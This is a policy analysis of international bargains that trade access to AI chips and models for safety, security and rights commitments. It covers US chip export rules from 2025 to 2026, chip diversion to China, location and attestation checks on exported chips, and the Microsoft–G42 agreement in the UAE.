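O'Keefe's plan relies on control of the chip supply chain. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the chain's value, so together they can exclude a country that refuses their terms.

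Members would regulate frontier AI at home, but only to prevent global catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over an AI system. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, partly to compensate others for the burden of regulation. All members would keep high-risk AI from non-members through export controls on chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. In the model above, sharing benefits raises V, the value of access, and export controls lower A, the value of doing without it.

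O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international regulator run their AI industries. Members would instead write common standards into their own laws, then submit to inspections by the central body and reviews by one another. He admits that nobody knows whether such monitoring can work at an acceptable cost. Governments may also be lenient with companies they regard as national champions, and even more lenient with AI they develop themselves.

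Expulsion is a severe penalty, but it would also release the expelled country from its promise to regulate, so members would probably hesitate to use it for anything short of a flagrant breach.

O'Keefe also warns that a recipient could defect and keep what others had shared with it, such as computing power and model weights. He concludes that sharing must empower recipients and still withstand their defection, which is difficult because the two aims conflict. The possible benefits he lists include subsidised use of hosted models, which suppliers could withdraw. They also include cash and training, which suppliers could not take back but which would not give the recipient a frontier model. Chips located in the recipient country would make it more independent, but it would keep them if it left the agreement. The benefits that are safest for the supplier therefore tend to leave the recipient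 most dependent.

The plan would also have to compete with Chinese offers with fewer conditions. O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China built its own advanced chip industry and did not join. He therefore leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

### Adding a condition on repression

Amodei's coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another against hostile uses of AI and cooperate on matters such as drug approval and unemployment. The aim is to increase both the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion over time.

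The coalition would combine safety and rights conditions, both extending rules that Amodei recommends for the United States. On safety, independent evaluators would test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. On rights, members would need safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States, including making autonomous weapons answerable to courts and legislatures, banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, and stopping the state from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance.

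These two sets of conditions need very different checks. Evaluators can test a model's knowledge of pathogens in a laboratory before its release. To learn whether a police force uses AI to track dissidents, they would need repeated access to the police force. Amodei describes the testing of models within a country in some detail, including whether a government agency or licensed private firms should do it. For the coalition, he names no inspector, no procedure for admitting a country and no penalty for breaking the rules, so p and q are both unspecified. Each member would retain "full authority over its own affairs".

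Amodei also doesn't explain what would happen to a country that met only the safety conditions or only the rights conditions. His wording suggests that the coalition should refuse, for example, a monarchy that tests its models strictly but runs a surveillance state. But members would also rely on one another for defence, and American arms sales to Saudi Arabia show that a partner's strategic value can easily outweigh its conduct. The European Union's experience is also discouraging, since its newer members followed market rules much better than democratic ones after joining.

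Most democracies could reject AI-powered repression without giving up much, while a government that depends on surveillance might refuse whatever the coalition offered. The countries that join may therefore be mostly those that would have behaved well anyway, as Spilker and Böhmelt suspected of trade agreements with human rights clauses. The coalition could still be useful to its members, but their low rate of repression would be weak evidence that the bargain worked.

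### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed dividing the work of verification between national governments and the International AI Organization. Each government would license the largest training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. The organisation would judge whether each country's laws met the common standard and whether its regulator could enforce them. Foreign inspectors would not need to see how a company trains its models, which should make the scheme more acceptable to states with secrets to protect. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, which would lower its cost of complying.

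The design borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF members review one another. Experts from several countries study a member's laws, visit the country, and question its regulators and banks. They assess whether the laws meet the standard and, separately, whether those laws achieve 11 practical outcomes, since a government can pass a good law and never enforce it. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks warier of dealing with them.

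Trager and colleagues expect their organisation to assess results in a similar way. This may be harder for AI, because a country that has had no AI catastrophe may have a good regulator or may just have been lucky, whereas financial reviewers can count prosecutions and confiscated assets. AI reviewers would need other evidence, such as whether the regulator had ever delayed a model or found an unlicensed training run.

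Aviation provides the model for the penalty. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short. Under the AI proposal, members would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. A country might have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Normally, each government hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing an offender. Here, punishment would follow by default unless governments acted to stop it. This would raise q, the chance of punishment after detection, well above its level in American nuclear and arms export law, where a president can waive the penalty.

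The same feature would make the agreement harder to start, and if one large market left, others might follow. An import ban would also be hard to apply to software, as the proposal acknowledges. Customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a machine. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, not the systems states build for their armies and intelligence services, so it could secure safety conditions while doing little about some of the most serious threats to people's rights.

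Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is simpler because it relies on chips alone. It would cover only the most advanced AI chips, roughly one in every 400,000 chips of all kinds. Many steps in their production involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of who owns the chips, and random audits could then check it. Members might be more willing to stop a country that broke the rules from buying chips than to expel it, because the country could buy again once it complied.

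Belfield acknowledges several weaknesses. The agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and research into algorithms that need fewer chips. The agreement would lose much of its purpose if developers stopped needing enormous amounts of computing power. It could also reproduce the resentment that the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused by letting only some states have a dangerous technology. Belfield expected Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to object to such limits, since both wanted many chips and neither had an effective system for regulating frontier AI. The US statement approving chips for G42 and Humain did not mention such a system.

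### What access is worth to poorer countries

All these plans assume that recipients want what the suppliers offer. Dennis and colleagues point out that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and that only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. In January 2025, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT would have cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Governments there would have little reason to accept burdensome conditions for hosted access alone, and might prefer electricity, training or money.

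Dennis and colleagues therefore consider three things that suppliers could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and profits. Profits are the most flexible, but companies and taxpayers would be reluctant to part with them. Sharing resources might persuade a country not to race for the most powerful AI, since it would benefit without winning. But if sharing them brought a lagging country close to the leaders, it could tempt that country into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

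*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford (2025), combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), written for an AI summit in India in February 2026, makes more specific suggestions. ("Global Majority" means the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America.) The suggestions include computing credits, datasets in many languages, shared patents and a commitment by governments to support open-weight models. They come with safeguards against misuse, but a country's access would not depend on how its government behaved.

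Sharing AI without conditions can weaken a conditional offer, because a country keeps what it was given even if it refuses the offer. This matters little if the conditional offer contains different things. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and applications for development. A supplier could give these away and still set conditions on frontier chips, because a country with better rural internet would still need the chips to run a large data centre.

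### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" sets out commitments but doesn't offer access to AI in exchange for them. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham will seek agreement on four guardrails when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The guardrails are that humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

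The announcement of 30 November does not condition access to chips or models on such commitments. Burnham offers other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models, without attaching conditions. Britain could hardly enforce a bargain over chips alone because it does not control their supply. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, as do India and Saudi Arabia, so the compact would at least bring suppliers and likely recipients into the same negotiation.

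### Rules written by a closed group

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation but objects to his international plan. Ryan, a former UN official, argues that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people whatever alliances their governments had joined, so inspectors need to see where the risks arise, including in countries the coalition distrusts. Ryan also argues that governments are more likely to respect rules they helped to write. In Amodei's essay, developing countries appear only as possible beneficiaries, although weak hospitals and poor cyber defences leave many of them especially exposed. Ryan adds that democracies undermine their claim to authority when they make rules for people they have shut out.

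The gap in verification matters less the more the suppliers control the technology. A coalition has little need to inspect a country that cannot build a frontier model without the coalition's chips, but it does need to inspect one that makes its own chips. A country that the coalition has excluded, however, has no reason to let inspectors in.

Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major advance in AI. The most exposed countries would play a central role in setting standards, and experts would design checks that rivals could accept without trusting each other. A body broader than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He concedes that this would be difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, ending a decade of negotiation. Ryan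 takes this as a reason to start early. The rejection is also evidence that one powerful government can block an agreement meant for everyone, which is a reason to begin with a smaller group.

Trager and colleagues think a small group may be necessary for quick agreement, and that its existence could help bring about a wider one, because countries that hold out could no longer prevent rules altogether. O'Keefe would admit most states willing to comply, and Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. A UN body would also have no chips to withhold, so it would still depend on the supplier states to enforce its decisions.

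Both sides can appeal to nuclear history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA brought rivals under common rules, as Ryan says, but the much smaller Nuclear Suppliers Group decided what its members would sell and on what terms. AI governance could be divided similarly, with a broad body setting and checking standards and a narrow group controlling exports. This would answer much of the objection about verification but only part of the one about legitimacy, since the suppliers could still make exceptions for countries they favor, as they did for India.

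### Access as something owed

Some writers reject the idea that access is a reward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative appeals to the internationally recognised right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. Okolo and Raji (2026) worry that governance could deepen global inequality instead of reducing it, and they call for a redistribution of resources and meaningful participation in AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries jointly manage computing power, data, algorithms and chips so that no one can monopolise them.

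Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distrust the word "sharing" because it can obscure dependence and what poorer countries contributed to the profits. They point to global health, where countries that provided genetic material for research have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. They would prefer that developing countries bargain for themselves. India, for instance, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, and might use that position to set conditions too, demanding both frontier models and the means to develop its own.

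Even if access is a right, some conditions may be compatible with it. People have a claim to the benefits of science, but others have a claim not to be killed by a weapon that science made easier to build. Requiring recipients to guard dangerous models is therefore fairly easy to defend, provided that suppliers do the same. Requiring them to join export controls against a third country is harder to defend, because it mainly serves the supplier's foreign policy. Rights conditions are awkward because they protect the citizens to whom access is owed, but enforcing them may take access away from those same citizens, much as European tariffs fell on Cambodian garment workers.

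Another reply is that the conditions may be less of a burden than suppliers assume. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that investment in safety supports lasting innovation in emerging economies. If they are right, a supplier might achieve more by helping to pay for a country's safety work than by making that work a condition of access.

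### Who would judge the supplier?

The agreements would bind suppliers as well as recipients. The United States would have to regulate its own developers, and under Chips for Peace it would owe benefits to poorer members. But American companies design the chips, so most other countries cannot threaten to cut off the US supply. American allies have some leverage, because the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines and a Taiwanese company manufactures about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. But both governments depend on American protection and would be very reluctant to use that leverage. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the most powerful members but does not say what they would be.

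Trager and colleagues offer a more plausible penalty. If the United States lost its certification, American AI companies would lose customers in every member country. Those customers would suffer too, so governments that relied on American models might look for reasons to renew the certificate. Trager and colleagues also suggest persuading the most advanced AI states to join by giving them a greater say in running the organisation, which means these states would help govern the body that judged them.

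In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies. The FATF did not put the country on its grey list, but in 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from that law. Peer review seems able to add to the pressure on a powerful state, but not to make it keep a reform.

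Amodei writes that American agencies can legally buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants Congress to stop this. Under his proposal, the United States would be the coalition's most important supplier, but until Congress acts, it would fall short of the rights safeguards it demanded of others. Nobody could require it to change, because every member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

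Recipients would also need protection against a supplier that withdrew access without good cause. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could let a country come to depend on its models, then threaten to remove them unless the country adopted an unrelated policy. The state could also restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through ordinary trade, then demand concessions for lifting the restriction. An independent panel could rule on whether a cut-off was justified, and the supplier could deposit money that the recipient would collect if it lost access while keeping its promises. Neither O'Keefe nor Amodei proposes a guarantee of this kind.

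## US rules on AI chip exports since 2025

The United States briefly had chip export rules that came close to offering access worldwide in exchange for commitments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared a week before President Joe Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for recipients that posed little risk or accepted conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026 and issued a narrower rule that November.

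### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule put the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, in a favoured group. Companies from these places could usually buy chips without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The rule counted a model as frontier if its weights were unpublished and its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, unless a published model was equally capable. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, stayed under strict existing controls. All other countries, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia, formed a middle group that could buy chips up to a limit.

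BIS set the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800. A country in the middle group could import chips totalling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Most data centres contain far fewer chips than that.

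A government could get its country's limit raised by up to 100 per cent, or another 50,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. The assurance did not oblige the government to regulate AI or restrain its police.

The Carnegie Endowment criticised the rule for not telling governments in the middle group how they could join the favoured one. India and Israel had complained about their exclusion, and the favoured group also left out Poland, Portugal and much of Eastern Europe. The United States gave up its strongest inducement by not offering these countries a place in that group, which would have removed their limit altogether instead of doubling it.

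### Terms for trusted data centres

A data centre owner could get many more chips by becoming a "validated end user", a status that BIS grants after vetting. Companies from the middle group could apply to build in one country at a time. Their allowance in each country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5 billion in 2027, or from roughly 40,000 to 320,000 H100s, and did not count towards the country's own limit. BIS chose these figures to keep the companies about a year behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. The companies could still become large users of AI.

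Companies from the favoured group could apply once for permission to build almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power within the group, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The terms for trusted data centres filled 19 numbered paragraphs, most of them about theft, diversion or Chinese influence. An outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centre met the US government's standards for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Server rooms could not have windows. The owner needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. It had to vet staff, track chips in transit, report its stock of chips twice a year and let BIS audit its records and buildings.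 It also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies in embargoed countries.

The rule was especially strict about frontier model weights. Owners had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for a thief to extract the weights within six months, the owner had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined interface. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second.

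The closest thing to a new safety condition was a limit on training. Without BIS's permission, a trusted owner could not train a frontier model outside the favoured countries, or rent computing power for that purpose to a company from outside them. BIS expected that keeping the largest clusters in the United States and the favoured countries would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the technology spread. But the rule did not require anyone to test models for dangerous capabilities, or governments to license developers, as Trager and colleagues had proposed. Owners also had to follow existing US restrictions on exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

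Two of the 19 paragraphs mentioned human rights. An applicant needed a record of respecting them or a credible plan to do so. It also had to ensure that its chips did not support censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, or abusive genetic collection. These terms were more specific than anything in the Arms Export Control Act, but BIS would have depended heavily on the owner's monitoring and records to find out what customers were doing.

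An owner that broke the terms could lose its trusted status in one country or worldwide, and with it access to future chips. It could also lose the status without doing anything wrong, if its government or the US government ended the agreement between them.

### Repeal and a withdrawn replacement

BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Morrison Foerster notes that the industry and US allies had protested. The administration promised something simpler but issued no general replacement for more than a year.

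In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular countries, and the government can support the sales with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The companies must comply with export controls, but the order does not require buyers to make new commitments on safety or human rights. A buyer's main commitment is the commercial one of building its AI services on American technology. This may create leverage later, since switching suppliers would be expensive for a country that has bought the whole package.

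The administration also relaxed its terms for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not cause shortages for American customers, and that China would receive no more than half as many units of a product as the United States. The Chinese buyer had to change its behaviour in only one way, by screening out unauthorised remote users.

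In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). For up to 100,000 chips, the draft reportedly called for assurances from the recipient's government. For 200,000 or more, the department considered requiring security guarantees or foreign investment in US data centres, Freifeld reported for Reuters. If either would have been enough, a rich country could have invested in US data centres instead of giving security guarantees.

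The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. An administration official called the discussions preliminary. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to achieve global AI dominance while protecting national security. A week earlier, the department had promised that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people who knew the draft thought it looked burdensome too.

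### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers rented computing power and took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence if an exporter knows that a data centre will provide companies from embargoed countries with more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia would be at least three times this threshold.

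The rule counts the computing power of linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers may need a licence before leasing them to a Chinese company. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster.

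The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries, Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Chips for American companies are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install nearby without one. This gives the competitor a commercial advantage, but it also leaves more of the region's computing power with companies that US officials can regulate directly.

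In 2025, governments could earn a higher limit under the Diffusion Rule by giving assurances. In its summary of the new rule, BIS instead threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It describes no reward for governments that improve their enforcement.

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule at the same time, including its control on model weights. The limit on training frontier models had depended on that control.

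### How few conditions concern safety or rights

The table below lists the main conditions in each measure. The standing restrictions on weapons uses apply throughout, so the safety column lists only what each measure added.

| Measure | Security | Safety | Rights | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Guarded data centres, vetted staff, inventories, no transfers to embargoed countries | Limit on training frontier models outside the favoured group | No use for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection | American companies with trusted status keep half their computing power at home |
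| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 order | Compliance with export controls; cybersecurity in the package | None | None | Purchase of American technology as a package |
| Licence policy for China, January 2026 | Screening of remote users | None | None | No shortages for US customers; sales to China capped at half of US sales |
| Draft rule, March 2026 (withdrawn) | Government assurances; security guarantees for the largest orders | None reported | None reported | Investment in US data centres |
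| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Checks on customers' ownership; licences for remote supply and for five more countries | None in its summary | None in its summary | Exemption for American companies |

Some conditions fit more than one column. Removing Chinese equipment from a data centre may prevent spying, and it also helps American manufacturers. The November rule could contribute to safety by making it harder for some developers to train powerful models, regardless of what precautions those developers take. Individual licences, such as those for the Gulf, can add terms that are not in the general rules.

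Only the Diffusion Rule required specific human rights promises from recipients, and BIS never enforced it. BIS had cited mass surveillance as one reason for restricting chip sales to China in 2022, but it responded by refusing to supply a country it distrusted. A rights condition would instead require a government that receives chips to change its behavior. None of the measures required a recipient's government to regulate dangerous AI, which was the central promise in Chips for Peace.

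### Why a recipient might wait

A company that wants trusted status has to spend money before it gets any benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting the security terms costs 10 units and the extra chips would be worth 30 if the rule lasts. Investing then makes financial sense only if the company thinks the rule has more than a one-in-three chance of lasting. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months, and its draft replacement spent about two weeks under review. After seeing this, a company could reasonably put the chance below one in three.

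The repeal took no chips away from companies that had complied, and it gave many buyers easier access than the rule would have. But it weakened the incentive to comply, much as an unfair cut-off would have. A company that had started work on its guards and audits got nothing extra for it, while its competitors had saved money by waiting. A government that had begun drafting an export control law to earn a higher limit would have been in the same position.

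However, good security protects valuable chips under any rule, and the United States again required strict security when it approved sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025. The prohibitions also changed much more slowly than the rewards for extra commitments. A 2023 licence requirement for the foreign subsidiaries of companies from embargoed countries persisted through all the changes, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). Spending on checks of customers' ownership would therefore have been useful throughout.

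Still, BIS had to issue that guidance because companies were unsure which requirements had survived the May 2025 announcement. The November rule adds to the uncertainty. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre projects "contestable", so operators that thought they had obeyed the old rules may have to defend past decisions. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the deadline for existing services.

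Recipients may also struggle to know whose assurances to rely on. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Companies that have spent years building a relationship with BIS, the licensing agency, may now wonder how much it decides.

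Separate deals with each country might not be more stable than a worldwide rule. The Carnegie Endowment warned that the State and Commerce Departments lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of deals at once, and that the United States might trade valuable technology for minor concessions such as soybean purchases. Under a worldwide rule, every recipient at least knows the conditions in advance, provided that the rule stays in force.

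### Diversion and the people who look for it

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China in breach of US rules. In a 2025 CNAS study, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median estimate is nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's basic limit for a middle-group country over three years, counted in H100s.

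Known cases account for only a small part of the median estimate. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. A much larger suspected case involves Megaspeed, which reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips. Johnson reports that some of these chips may have gone to China.

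Diversion also shifts to other countries when the rules change. The United States tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in South-East Asia. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that restrictions there would push it elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. The inclusion of Brazil in the November 2026 rule is consistent with this prediction, although BIS does not explain in the rule's summary why it chose each country.

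In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad to carry out checks, and one of them covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. By contrast, US embassy staff are supposed to count the most sensitive exported weapons every year.

A small staff could still detect missing chips if it had a complete register. If 1 per cent of a large stock of chips has gone missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. The sample size needed is almost the same for 20,000 chips as for 200,000. But inspectors need a reliable list to sample from, and the owner must not be able to choose which chips they inspect. The Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly inventories could have supplied such a list for trusted data centres.

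### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Electronic checks could cover many more chips than inspectors can visit. The Diffusion Rule asked some applicants to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, and suggested timing messages to nearby secure servers. The method relies on the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If a server receives a reply t milliseconds after sending a message, the signal has travelled at most 200t km in both directions together. So:

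Greatest possible distance = (200 × t) ÷ 2 = 100t km

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that the server knows which chip answered. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may just have a poor connection.

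How much a fast reply reveals about a chip's location depends on where the server is. Hainan, China's island province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. For a server in Bangkok, the reply would have to arrive within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China, because the southern edge of Yunnan province is only a little over 800 km away. The reply time to a single server in Singapore also could not show whether a chip was in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia. Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance implied by each reply time.

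Location checks were in commercial use by late 2026, when Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for non-US neoclouds. As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement by giving the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a location mechanism on exported advanced chips. Exporters would also have to report credible signs of diversion or tampering. Nvidia's policy already achieves part of this, but it does not bind other chipmakers, and Nvidia can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

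### Reporting what a chip computes

Location checks do not show what a chip is computing, but attestation, a feature of Nvidia's chips since the H100, can help a little. The chip produces a signed statement about the firmware it is running and whether certain protections are switched on. An inspector could use this statement to confirm that nobody has altered the monitoring software, but it does not reveal what a customer's program is for.

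More ambitious proposals remain at the research stage. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of a model's weights during training. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat short parts of the run and check the results against the fingerprints. If inspectors checked enough chips, a developer would find it hard to hide a very large run. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed putting each chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which would check the chip's work against agreed rules and could block any work that broke them.

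These designs suit safety conditions better than rights conditions. A frontier training run uses a very large amount of computing power, which hardware can measure. Matching protesters' faces uses far less, and the calculations resemble those for sorting personal photos. To enforce the Diffusion Rule's ban on unlawful surveillance, a supplier would still have needed to know who the customer was, whose faces were in the database and what local law allowed.

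Data centre operators already need to know something about what their customers are computing. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on social media. An operator that rents chips to a Chinese video company must therefore find out whether the company is ranking videos or training a language model. Until better tools exist, it must rely largely on contracts, patterns of computer use and what the customer tells it.

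## The United Arab Emirates: chips in return for assurances

G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), gave up Chinese equipment and investments and accepted security terms to get advanced American chips. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, so a promise by G42 is close to a promise by the state. The United States at first licensed small numbers of chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. By July 2026 it had stopped requiring licences for chips going to G42 or the Emirati government.

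### What G42 gave up

American officials had criticised G42 for its links to Chinese companies, some of them connected to China's army and intelligence services. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* cites a G42 representative as saying that in November 2023 the company sold its stakes in ByteDance, which then owned TikTok, and in the hardware makers xFusion and Honor. G42 also said it scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

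The sale of the stakes is weaker evidence than the scrapped hardware. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the stakes had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoun also oversees. CSIS considered this closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment. CSIS also found it odd that China made no public complaint, since it has retaliated against other countries for removing its equipment, and suggested that the Chinese and Emirati governments might have a quiet understanding.

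Other Emirati companies kept their Chinese partners. The state telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covered work on its data centres. At the time, e& owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE.

### An agreement between two companies

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, though neither government is a party to it.

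The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) adds that G42 was adopting Microsoft's responsible AI policies. These policies govern the design and use of applications and require red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These safety conditions apply to the two companies' own products and do not commit the UAE to regulate dangerous AI.

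Two other terms are known only from press reports. According to a September 2024 Semafor article cited by CSIS, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armies.

A compliance committee from Microsoft and G42 meets every quarter, and their staff review progress every week. Microsoft says that both governments support and oversee this work. Semafor also reported that contractors for the US Defense Department audit the data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit. Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 breaks its promises. Microsoft, which owns part of G42 and has a seat on its board, is therefore the first to judge whether G42 has kept them.

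Microsoft and G42 have described the agreement publicly but have not published its text, so outsiders cannot tell how it defines surveillance, whether it exempts the police or intelligence services, or how large the penalties are.

### Chips licensed and chips delivered

The first chips went to Microsoft. Licences from the Biden administration allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, in the UAE. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more that September, as newer GB300s. An H100 has about three times the total processing performance of an A100. If Microsoft used that measure, the two sets of licences total about 26,000 H100s, roughly half of what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country over three years.

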